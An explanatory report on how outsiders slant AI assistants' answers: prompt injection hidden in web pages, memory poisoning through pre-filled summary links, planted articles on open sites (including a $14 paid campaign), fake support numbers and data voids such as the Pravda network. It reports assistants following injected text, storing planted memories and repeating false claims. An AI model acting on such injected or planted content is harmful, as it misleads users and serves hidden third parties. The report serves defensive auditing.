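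Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer restrictions, as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 at resisting malicious attacks. It also had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic also reports better resistance in Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. Models change quickly, and by 1 September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 had already introduced a successor to the model in the table.

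The coding and computer-use tests involve agents, and an attack on an agent usually counts as successful if the agent takes an unwanted action. Slanting a comparison of suppliers slightly is a different aim, and the result is probably harder to spot, so these figures apply to it only loosely. The summarising test is closer to the purchasing manager's situation. Across all 5,200 runs, the models followed the injected text 81 times, or 1.6%.

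Khodayari and colleagues found that the format of the page mattered more than the size of the model. Models followed the injected text in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received the HTML, the code behind the page. The HTML shows that a sentence was hidden, and converting the page to plain text removes that clue. But HTML is long, and about a fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error, so part of the lower rate comes from runs that produced no answer. In six cases a model pointed out the injected instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

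An assistant without protection can perform far worse. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes Gibney's laboratory test at Forcepoint of an e-mail summariser with no guards. He set the criteria for success in advance and ran both ordinary and injected e-mails through it. The hidden text in the injected e-mails took over the summary every time. A summariser that a company builds from a model and a short prompt may be closer to this one than to any described in a system card.

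### What people plant on web pages

Khodayari and colleagues also searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injected texts on 11,700 pages. That is roughly one page in 100,000, though they consider it a lower bound because their search missed unusual wording and most pages behind a login. About half of the texts are in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page. Texts in headers reach a model only if the software passes on the raw response.

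About a tenth of the texts, 1,521, are meant to improve somebody's reputation. They promote a product or a page, demand a favourable review, or tell the model to cite a particular source. Such attempts to slant AI answers are far more common than attempts to steal data, which appear in only 13 texts. Most of the texts have nothing to do with recommendations. The largest group is meant to make AI systems produce rubbish, and many others forbid the reuse of personal data or are meant to expose bots.

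Even so, the 1,521 texts came from only 139 hosts, and just two hosts carried all 542 demands for citation. Site operators placed about 80% of the injected texts, so an injection is more likely to be on a supplier's own website than in a stranger's comment on a forum. The texts also tend to last, since 66% of the affected pages that the researchers could find in a web archive from a year earlier already contained an injection.

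In April 2026, Google reported a similar search of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion pages a month. Google searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match and then checked the results by hand. It found site owners telling assistants to promote their business over others, including one elaborate text apparently produced by an automated marketing suite. Other web authors only asked AI tools to add useful context to their summaries, which meets the definition of injection but needn't be manipulative. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but that category covers theft and destruction, so the figure can't be used to judge whether self-promotion is increasing.

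The individual cases show what an altered answer might look like:

- A spa's website contained hidden text telling models to write only praise and to claim advantages over competitors, according to Unit 42.
- A job candidate's personal site carried a concealed instruction to rate him as extremely well qualified.
- The footer of a technical blog had a hidden paragraph, which Sewani found, telling summarisers to credit the author by name and steer readers towards his consulting services.
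- Another page falsely invoked copyright to make assistants refuse questions about its content and offer a poem instead.

Unit 42 also found a scam advertisement for military glasses with 24 separate injection attempts on one page, all meant to make an automated ad checker approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on an ad checker in real use. The other field studies show that injected text exists, but they don't trace whether it affected any real user's answer.

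The two studies also differ on how much of the instruction text is hidden. In Unit 42's data, visible plain text was the most common method, at 37.8%. Khodayari and colleagues found that readers could see only about 5% of the texts embedded in the body of pages. Unit 42 used its own security data and the academic team used web crawls, so the samples differ and neither figure is a safe guide to the web as a whole.

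Instructions hidden in a web page take effect only when an assistant reads the page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, found by the security firm Zscaler, in which attackers raised their pages in search results and hid instructions in them. One campaign used fake software documentation to run a payment scam. Injected text can also change the order in which an assistant recommends products.

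### Memory poisoning and the summary buttons

Memory poisoning makes an injected instruction outlast the conversation in which the assistant read it. According to *PersistBench* (2026), conversational assistants increasingly store what they remember as text and insert it into the system context of later conversations, alongside the vendor's standing instructions. An instruction hidden in a supplier's PDF can therefore reappear in a conversation a month later, with no sign of its origin and with more authority than it had in the PDF.

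Microsoft's security researchers published the main field study in February 2026. They studied websites with buttons that offer an AI summary of the page. Each button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The most aggressive prompts put whole paragraphs of marketing copy into the assistant's memory.

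*MEMORY Wins All* (2026) compares such attacks by who writes the memory, how the slanted content reaches the writer, and how the instruction to keep it gets there. Here the assistant writes the memory, and both the content and the instruction arrive through the link. An outsider wrote the prompt, but it enters the conversation as the user's own message, so in form this is a direct injection by a user who hasn't read it. Marking outside text as untrusted does little good because the software treats the prompt as a command from the user, whom it is supposed to obey.

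Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in e-mail traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools for building such buttons are freely available, which probably explains why the practice has spread.

The study counted attempts, so it doesn't show how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the note, or whether any recommendation changed. Microsoft says the effects varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud provider is invented.

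If the note does stay in the assistant's memory, it creates a further risk. Many of the sites also host comments or forums, and an assistant that has learned to treat a site as reliable may also rely on whatever strangers post there.

### Does a planted memory last?

A planted memory changes a later answer only if the assistant stores it, brings it back in a later conversation and acts on it. The overall chance is the product of the three:

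P(altered answer) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

Pulipaka and colleagues measured each factor separately on six models from spring 2026. For GPT-5.5, when the assistant managed its own memory and the later question concerned a related subject, the factors were 0.998, 0.92 and 0.54, which multiply to about 50%. Across the models, the study's end-to-end estimates for preferences and beliefs ranged from 41.0% to 73.9%, but were 1% or less on unrelated questions. A false note that the manager prefers supplier C would therefore show up when she asks about packaging but rarely otherwise, so a general check of the assistant might easily miss it. Commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to plant.

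These rates reflect a skilled attack, in which the researchers had an AI system refine the text over many rounds. A cruder method, adding a made-up user review to the end of a document, succeeded in 79.0% of trials on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 4.2% on GPT-5.5 and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts that Microsoft found look more like the cruder method, but they have an advantage because the assistant receives them as the user's own words.

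The team also tried the attack on live products, using cases picked from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The results therefore confirm that real products are vulnerable, but not how often the attack would succeed in general.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked a single planted instruction through later sessions. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five open-source memory systems, inserting the instruction once, in the result of a tool the assistant used during its first task. With ordinary wording, the instruction affected at least one later task in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. Optimising the wording for each system raised the range to 30.1% to 71.0%. Differences in storage explain little of the variation between systems, because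 four of the five stored the ordinary version nearly every time. One of those four retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, and another in 90%.

A well-filled memory offers some protection. Yang and colleagues tested this by first loading about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, so that the planted instruction was one stored item among many. In one system, Letta, the instruction then had no later effect. In another, Memora, 45.2% of runs still had at least one affected task, although only 5.3% of individual tasks were affected. Staff who have just switched memory on may therefore be the most exposed. The planted instructions in this study concerned actions in office, travel, banking and messaging software, so its figures are only a rough guide to slanted recommendations.

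Deleting the source of a malicious instruction doesn't delete the instruction from an assistant's memory. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an assistant takes a malicious instruction from an external note and keeps it after somebody deletes the note. The assistant goes on completing its tasks successfully, so it seems to the user to be working normally.

### Signs to look for

Pre-filled links are the easiest sign to search for. Microsoft advises security teams to search e-mail, chat messages and web proxy logs for links that lead to an AI assistant and carry a ready-made prompt with words about remembering, trust, citation or future conversations. A match shows that a link arrived, and click records show who opened it, but neither shows that the assistant stored anything. Microsoft's queries for its own products cover at most the last 30 days, and a planted memory can last much longer,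 so finding no links doesn't rule out a planted memory in an assistant that somebody has used for a year.

The stored memories are better evidence. Most assistants let users view and delete them, and if an entry names a company as trusted or preferred, it is worth asking the user where it came from. The manager should be suspicious of a note about C that she doesn't remember making. But a planted entry may be worded as her own preference and look just like the real ones. It helps if the system records when it saved each entry and what the user had open at the time.

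Deleting one entry may not be enough, because assistants write new memories based on old ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests with optimised wording, 37% to 63% of the later sessions in which the planted text resurfaced involved a copy or rewritten version that the system had saved after the original. Whoever cleans up should search for every entry that mentions the same company or repeats the same instruction.

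Text in a document or web page that the model receives but a reader can't see is a warning sign. To find it, an organisation can compare the text that the software extracted with the page as it appears on screen. Khodayari and colleagues did this by opening each page in a browser, finding the suspect sentence and testing whether it was too small or too faint to read, covered, or outside the visible area. Legitimate pages also contain invisible text, such as image descriptions for blind visitors, but a hidden sentence that gives orders to an AI system is much harder to explain innocently. The comparison will miss instructions in plain view, which Unit 42's figures suggest are common.

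None of this is possible afterwards unless the organisation has kept what the model read. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. He adds that attackers usually need several tries to get their text right, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early warning. For an assistant that only writes answers and calls no tools, the saved input is the main record. The manager's colleagues can at least use it to check whether C's bid contained a hidden line.

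## Sources on which almost anyone can publish

An outsider can change an assistant's answer by publishing an ordinary article on a website that the assistant tends to read. The model may use the article as it would any other source. Such an article contains no hidden text or instructions, so checks for injected text won't catch it.

### Retrieved, used, cited or only listed

Suppose someone posts an article in praise of supplier C on a public site, and the purchasing manager then asks her assistant about packaging film. Source selection can have four outcomes for the article, and they are easy to confuse:

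- The assistant retrieves it, so its text is among the passages that the model receives.
- The model uses it, so the answer would have been different without it.
- The answer cites it, with a link attached to a particular statement.
- The answer only lists it among the links beside the text, and no statement depends on it.

The manager sees only the links, which don't reliably show which sources the AI used. Researchers can count the links, but to detect whether the AI used the article, they first have to put something recognisable in it.

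### Frequent citation is not a sign of quality

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues asked each of ten consumer AI platforms the same 120 questions once. Four of the platforms were from the English-language market and six were Chinese. The researchers divided the questions evenly between product recommendations, technical documentation, news and opinion, and wrote about half in English and half in Chinese. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains (roughly, websites). Grok supplied more than a third of the citations, so the pooled totals disproportionately reflect the sources it cites.

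Only 288 domains had five or more citations. Each platform's 20 most-cited domains accounted for between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Wenxin, from the Chinese search company Baidu) of its citations.

An AI assistant can cite a site often for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, and ownership seems to be one of them. Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, gave 24.4% of its citations to sites belonging to Baidu or its affiliates, 13.7 times those sites' share on the other platforms. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, gave 25.9% to its own company's sites, 13.5 times their share elsewhere. Competitors would presumably cite these sites more if they were simply the best sources.

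The platforms also draw on different sources, partly because the Chinese and English platforms use largely separate sets of sites. On average, two platforms shared only six or seven of their top 20 domains, and at least five in six of all the domains appeared on only one platform. Some pairs overlap closely. Google AI and Grok shared eight of their top ten domains, but the top domain for both was Reddit, a discussion forum where most people write under pseudonyms.

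None of this makes the most cited sites unreliable. ChatGPT cited Wikipedia more than any other domain, and many people would choose Wikipedia themselves. A citation count measures how often users see a site, so somebody has to check the site's reliability separately.

### The citation-governance gap

A citation-governance gap exists when an AI assistant repeatedly cites a site on which almost anyone can publish. The site decides who may post, and its moderators check posts against their own rules. They have no reason to expect that a post will be used as evidence in, for example, a comparison of packaging suppliers. The AI service chooses which pages to cite but doesn't control what the moderators allow.

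Liu and colleagues found that ordinary users could publish on between six and ten of each platform's ten most cited domains, with an average of 8.2. They then chose 22 publishing sites that the platforms cited often or widely, tried to register three accounts on each, and published up to 20 harmless posts per account. On 15 of the 22, the barriers to opening an account and to posting were both low or medium. Posts on 18 sites appeared within minutes or with no visible delay. Obstacles on other sites included identity checks, a minimum number of followers, and a reputation score that users earn over time.

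The team picked sites that AI platforms cite, so the 15 out of 22 is not an estimate for the web as a whole. It also counts domains rather than pages. On a video site, a manufacturer's official channel and a stranger's upload share the same domain, so these figures don't show how many of the 17,211 citations led to a stranger's post.

Even a high barrier doesn't necessarily keep outsiders out. Reddit counted as difficult to publish on in the test because it requires a reputation score and its communities delete a lot of content. Yet Caswell (2026), in *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams*, reports on Cornell research in which a single short comment there swayed an AI search tool.

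### Tracing an article with markers

When an assistant repeats a claim from a published article, it may have picked up the claim elsewhere on the web. Liu and colleagues therefore included invented names, phrases and precise figures in their articles that existed nowhere else. If one of these details later appeared in an answer, it had almost certainly come from their article.

This works only if the marker was absent beforehand. For each invented topic t, they asked all N platforms about it before publishing and calculated its "prior knowledge density":

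PKD(t) = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ(t)

Here Sᵢ(t) is 1 if platform i gave at least one specific factual claim about the topic, and 0 otherwise. The team required a value below 0.05. With ten platforms the value moves in steps of 0.1, so a topic passed only if no platform gave such a claim. For subjects that people already discuss, the team applied the same test to the markers instead of the topic.

After publication they measured the cite rate, which is the share of answers that cite one of the articles, and the marker rate, which is the share whose text contains a marker. The marker rate is better evidence that a model used an article, but it probably misses some cases, because a model can adopt an article's general view without repeating any of its distinctive details. Neither rate measures whether a reader believed the answer.

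### An invented concept in the answers

In April 2026 the team published 27 articles on nine sites that the AI platforms favoured. Each site carried one article on each of three topics: an invented engineering protocol, an invented keyboard, and the real question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The team then questioned the ten platforms every day for a week.

| Topic | Platforms that cited an article | Cite rate after first citation | Marker rate after first citation |
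|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion question | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages in the table count only answers from the day a platform first cited an article on that topic, and they leave out platforms that never cited one. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker. These lower figures are the better estimate of how often a newly published article will show up in answers during its first week.

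The manager can't treat a link as proof of influence, because a platform can cite an article without repeating a marker. Perplexity cited an article about the invented protocol in 37.1% of 35 answers, and none of them contained a marker. Doubao cited the articles in 85.7% of its answers and repeated a marker in 65.7%. The totals also imply that two answers contained a marker even though the platform had not yet cited any article on that topic.

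To test whether the protocol had been a lucky choice of topic, the team invented ten more, including a snack shop, a toy and a theme park, and published three posts about each. The platforms cited posts about nine of them. The tenth, a scented storage box, failed on every platform, apparently because the platforms misread its name. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. These rates are higher than in the first experiment, no doubt partly because the team used only the three publishing sites that had worked best there.

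Doubao cited the invented protocol within a day, while citations in ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days to build up. The team deleted all 27 articles after the eleventh day, but Doubao was still citing the protocol articles on days 12 to 15. Deleting a false page therefore doesn't immediately remove it from answers.

### Where publication failed

Publishing had little effect without the right site. In another experiment, the team wrote matched pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations and placed one of each pair on a site that AI platforms often cite and the other on a site they rarely or never cite. In all five pairs, the often-cited site produced the first visible effect. The best result on the rarely or never cited sites came only after 20 posts, and a website that the team ran itself had no citations within a week even after 40. Supplier C's own blog may be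 just as invisible if it's new and nobody cites it.

Publishing more articles on a favoured site brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. Twenty articles on one site led to 128 citations across the platforms, compared with 24 for a single article. The test used a different invented topic for each quantity, so the topics may explain some of the difference. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of these articles at any quantity.

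DeepSeek was the most resistant platform, citing nothing in the first experiment or on any of the ten replication topics. It may refresh its index more slowly or search different sites, so this does not necessarily mean that it evaluates sources better.

Results also differed between the English-language and Chinese tools, so the headline result may not apply to a company that uses only English-language ones. After the first citation, ChatGPT, Google AI and Perplexity together repeated a marker from the protocol articles in 4 of 88 answers, while the four Chinese platforms that cited the articles did so in 45 of 85. Grok did so in 17 of 32, which is closer to the Chinese rate. The comparison isn't quite fair, because seven of the nine publishing sites were Chinese, and the English-language tools might have repeated markers more often if the campaign had been designed for them.

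Most of the successful topics also had no other pages about them, which greatly helps whoever publishes first. The opinion question had plenty of competing material, and the articles' distinctive claims almost never appeared in the answers to it. Liu and colleagues say they don't claim reliable control over arbitrary answers, rankings or recommendations. They tested consumer products through the ordinary interface, so a workplace assistant restricted to approved sites could behave quite differently.

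### A $14 purchase

Liu and colleagues also bought the service once, to see whether someone without their expertise could get the same result. They invented an imaging technique, filled the description with markers, and confirmed that ten AI platforms and three search engines had no information about it. They then approached a vendor, posing as researchers who wanted more attention for a new publication, and chose the cheapest option, at $14.

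The vendor received the payment at 18:16 and by 18:44 had delivered 13 public posts on five sites, four of which the AI platforms cite heavily. The team checked that every post was visible without a login, then began asking about the technique. At 19:44, an answer from Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated markers from it.

This single case involved one vendor, one topic and one AI platform that responded, so it can't establish a success rate. The topic had no competition, and the result gives no reason to think that $14 would move supplier C up a list of established packaging companies. It does confirm that the whole process, from payment to answer, can work within an hour and a half.

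The posts came from older accounts that had previously posted about unrelated commercial subjects. The restrictions on new accounts that the team measured do little to stop a vendor that already has older accounts.

### False support numbers

Fraudsters use the same route to get false contact details into AI answers. In September 2026 three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, published an investigation of false telephone numbers and links in answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), the researchers' detection system found active attacks on customers of 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks.

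The fraudsters post large numbers of false support details on social networks and on government and university websites. An official web address is therefore weak evidence that the details are genuine, because the site may let outsiders upload files. The Israeli news site mako, in *סומכים על התשובות מה-AI? כדאי שתקראו את זה* (2026), adds that the posts centre on urgent situations, such as a cancelled flight or a locked bank account, when people are likely to ring the first number they see. A professional-sounding call centre then overcharges callers or steals their login details.

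The figure of 374 is the number of brands under attack. It doesn't measure how often answers were false, or how many people rang a number or lost money. The researchers tested only questions in English.

Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes tests in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Only 9% of the answers that included such a shop warned the user against it. The results were worst for small brands. These figures measure exposure to fraud, not successful manipulation, because a fake shop can appear in an answer even if nobody tried to influence the chatbot.

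The AI companies did not accept the Israeli findings as a security flaw. Globes reports that Google considered misleading AI output outside the scope of its vulnerability reward programme, and that OpenAI closed the report because the results were not reproducible. Answers vary from one query to the next, but a false number that appears only occasionally can still cost somebody a lot of money. Several of the affected brands replied that they weren't responsible for fixing the problem because nobody had broken into their systems.

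A web-reading assistant is a bad place for staff to get a support number. If a delivery of film goes missing and the manager asks for supplier A's support line, she can't judge the reply by whether it sounds sensible, as she might with a comparison of bids, because a fake number looks much like a real one. Agreement between several sources doesn't help if the same fraudster posted them all.

She should take the number from the signed contract or go to A's website through an address she already knows. Her company could also keep a list of verified supplier contacts and set the assistant to answer such questions only from that list. None of the brands Globes names is an industrial supplier, but companies also book flights and use banks, so the travel desk and the finance department are the obvious places to start.

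### Auditing an assistant's citations

An organisation can check its own assistant for a citation-governance gap without access to the model. It needs real questions from its staff and a record of the links in each answer.

| What to check | How to check it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Which domains the assistant cites | Count the links per domain across the organisation's own questions | A narrow subject has few good sources |
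| Whether strangers can post there | Read the site's rules and find out who wrote the cited page | The page is a company's official account |
| How new the pages are | Compare the date of publication with the date of the first citation | The question concerns recent news |
| Whether separate sources share one origin | Compare figures, wording, posting times and the accounts' earlier subjects | Several sites reprinted a press release |

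One round of questions isn't enough to detect a planted page. If the page appears in 17.5% of answers, as the articles did in the first week of Liu and colleagues' main experiment, a single check will miss it more than four times out of five. Ten independent checks would all miss it about 15% of the time. Real answers to the same question aren't independent, so it's better to spread the checks over several days and vary the wording.

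The audit should cover each assistant separately, because a list of suspicious domains cited by ChatGPT may be almost useless for DeepSeek. It also helps to keep a dated copy of every cited page. The author may delete the page while the assistant is still citing it, and then nobody can compare the answer with its source.

The domain is only a starting point for the second check. A post on an open site by supplier A's verified account deserves more weight than an unsigned comparison on a respected news portal that sells space to contributors. An auditor who blocks every site with public posting would lose official channels and technical forums, some of which may be the best sources available.

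A page's age is most useful when considered alongside other signs. In the $14 purchase, an assistant cited a post that was about an hour old, from an account that had never posted about the subject before. An assistant may also cite an established trade magazine's report of a factory fire within the hour, but the magazine will have published earlier articles about the same industry.

Checking whether sources share an origin takes the most work and is probably the most revealing check. The manager might have taken the vendor's 13 posts on five sites for five sources that agreed. Unusual figures are easy to trace. If three articles all credit C's film with exactly the same improbable percentage, and none links to a test report, they should count as one source until somebody finds the original. Telephone numbers are even easier to trace, because searching for the digits brings up other pages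 that carry them, sometimes under the names of several different companies.

Liu and colleagues suggest most of these signals but did not test them as defences, and nobody yet knows how many planted pages they would catch or how many honest ones they would flag. A page that shows every sign may still be ordinary marketing, so the team advises against calling any single page a paid placement without outside evidence. The audit also covers only the pages the assistant links to. If the article praising C influenced the answer without a link, the organisation will find it only in a log of what the model read.

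## Questions on which little reliable material exists

Liu and colleagues had the most success with invented topics, which nobody else had written about. Almost nothing has been written about some real subjects, and an outsider who finds or creates such a subject has hardly any competitors.

A data void is a question or search term on which little or no reliable material exists. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but most of the first page came from weather, property and directory services that generate a page for every town in the country. Almost nobody searched for the name, and anyone with a new website and a little search optimisation could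 have reached the first page fairly easily.

A void can exist even where the facts are well documented, because it depends on the words people search with. In the 2019 edition of their report, Golebiewski and boyd describe five kinds. The first occurs when news breaks before reliable reports exist, and the second when somebody coins a term and surrounds it with content. The third occurs when writers abandon an old term that people still search for, and the fourth when two names for the same thing lead to different sets of pages. The fifth occurs when a question is so disturbing or loaded that few serious sources address it in the same words.

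### Why the answer doesn't look thin

A searcher can often see from a results page that sources are missing, and grow suspicious. The page may list directory entries, a forum thread and one very favourable website, but no newspaper or public authority. The search engine doesn't point this out. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that search engines at the time never indicated that there was too little information, because their designers wanted them to return something.

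An AI assistant replaces the list of search results with a few paragraphs and some links. Retrieval ranks documents only relative to each other. A planted page on a popular subject has to outrank hundreds of good ones, but where little reliable material exists, it may be retrieved simply because it contains the right words. The model probably learned little about the subject in training, so it has no knowledge to check the page against. It still writes as fluently as it would about a well-documented subject.

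The model could still tell the user that it found only one source, and sometimes it does.

### Fifty-six planted pages

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted content gets into answers and how often a warning comes with it. They drafted 90 harmless invented claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, and kept the 56 that passed their checks. Most of these were about topics on which ChatGPT could find little or nothing. They published one web page for each claim, including one that gave a reason for the false claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red.

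Twenty-five days after publication, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini-3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about all 56 claims. They asked each question in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 responses. The planted content appeared in 31% of them. Nearly all of these responses cited the page. A few used the content without a link, or only listed the page among their sources.

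The site hosting the page made the largest difference. The researchers used sites of high, medium and low visibility, judged by how established they were and how readily search engines indexed them.

| Visibility of the site | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (20 voids) | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| Medium (21 voids) | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| Low (15 voids) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

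The overall rate is 31%, but it rises to 42.3% without the low-visibility sites, so it depends on how many of those sites were chosen for the study. Optimising the pages' content for AI systems made no detectable difference.

These rates apply to users who ask about the planted term. Guerra and colleagues assumed that somebody had already steered the user towards it, perhaps in a forum or at a trade fair, and wrote the questions accordingly. They didn't test broad questions, so the 31% doesn't apply when the purchasing manager asks which film is best for wrapping cheese. It is much more relevant when she asks about a coating that a salesman mentioned that morning.

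The team also had no comparable set of well-covered topics, so the experiment can't show how much of the success was due to the lack of reliable material. The experiment may understate the problem in one respect, because a real campaign could publish several pages that seem to confirm each other.

The planted pages were most likely to succeed on questions about events in the news and least likely on questions about conspiracy theories. The researchers suggest that loaded questions may make the models more cautious, but they didn't test this. Some voids seem easier to exploit than others, and much of the variation remains unexplained.

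Only 26.8% of the 149 responses that used or cited a planted page contained a hedge or a warning about it. Planted content appeared in 28% of responses to sceptical questions and 34% of responses to excited ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Scepticism did make warnings more common. They accompanied 41% of the planted content in answers to sceptical questions, compared with 16% in answers to neutral ones, which presumably make up most questions at work.

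Using more of the planted page's vocabulary in the question also seemed to increase the rate, which rose from 31% to 39% when the researchers added two phrases from the page to each neutral question. A manager who pastes a paragraph from a sales brochure into her question may unintentionally have the same effect.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known argument about data voids concerns the Pravda network, roughly 150 websites that are separate from the older site Pravda.ru. They republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The sites look independent of one another, and many have names that suggest a local or specialist news service. They fit the earlier definition of manipulation because they hide where their content comes from.

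In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argues that the network publishes for machines. Its sites have almost no human readers. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, although the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. An operator who wanted human readers would probably not keep publishing so much for so few. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His speech shows that someone had thought of influencing AI this way, but not that the network's operators had the same aim.

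"LLM grooming" means publishing claims in bulk so that they enter training data or the search results that chatbots use. To measure how well this works, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of 450 responses, refuted them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots in April 2025, a month after NewsGuard's report. Only 5% of the responses supported a false claim, far below NewsGuard's figure. They conclude that chatbots cite the network mainly because nobody else has written about certain details.

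| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in an innocent, a leading and a malign way | 13 questions: 5 adapted from NewsGuard, 5 on niche claims, 3 on widely refuted claims |
| Sample | 10 chatbots, 450 responses | 4 chatbots in 2 countries, 416 responses |
| What counts as repeating | Stating the claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the claim |
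| Claim repeated | 33.55% | 5% |
| Link to a Pravda site | 56 responses (12.4%) | 34 responses (8%) |

The two teams' findings are much closer on how often the chatbots linked to the network than on how often the chatbots repeated its claims. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how the chatbots used the material.

The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. In a third of NewsGuard's questions, the tester posed as a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation, in some cases by getting round the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard gives only a combined total for all three styles of question, so readers can't tell how an ordinary user would have fared. Even small changes of wording may matter. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", about a ban that never happened, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. The question in Alyukov, Makhortykh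 and colleagues (2025) begins with "Did", and none of the answers linked to a Pravda site, according to the study's appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. NewsGuard's report may also have helped, because it had made a prominent refutation available online by the time of the later study.

Neither sample represents what people usually ask, because both teams started from claims that they knew to be false and that the network had spread. The 416 responses in the later study also come from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *Additional methodological details*, add that each chatbot automatically determined whether to search the web. A low rate could therefore partly reflect answers produced without a search.

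NewsGuard counts a claim repeated with a caution as misinformation, but Alyukov and colleagues don't. About ten of the responses in their study presented Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports", and NewsGuard might have counted these. Adding all ten would raise the 5% only to about 7.5%, so these cases alone don't explain the gap.

The pattern of the links is the best evidence for the data-void explanation. All 34 appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions or to the niche ones, such as those on detailed claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. None appeared in answers to the three questions on widely refuted claims. If the network had changed how the models answer questions about the war in general, links to its sites should have appeared in those answers too.

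Alyukov and colleagues also argue that the network isn't aiming at voids, because it translates all kinds of pro-Kremlin material, whether or not other media cover the subject. This argument is weaker, because anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without choosing them. Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, likewise holds that the findings don't contradict NewsGuard's, since propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) even describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids.

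The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether volume has an effect of its own, and less about intent. Three tests would help to decide this. Researchers could switch off web search and ask chatbots about claims that only the network has published. A model that still repeated them would have learned them in training, whereas a citation shows only that a search found the page. Researchers could also publish a reliable article on one of the niche claims and ask again some weeks later. If the links to the network disappeared, a scarcity of other sources was probably the cause. They could also compare claims that appeared in ten of the network's articles with claims that appeared in thousands, at similar levels of independent coverage. If chatbots repeated the second group more often, flooding would work even without a void. Records of what each chatbot retrieved would make these tests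 easier, but the AI companies hold them.

### Audits in 2026

Later audits have produced rates almost as far apart. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, report that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. This was true of questions about specific Kremlin narratives and even more so of general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier overestimates mainly to a lack of scale. But a small sample can make a figure too low as well as too high, so the choice of questions more likely explains figures that are consistently too high.

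*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), points the other way. GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics where it had already established a data void. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71%. The British think tank Demos got an intermediate result from 3,000 answers by five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). Demos tested claims from a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them.

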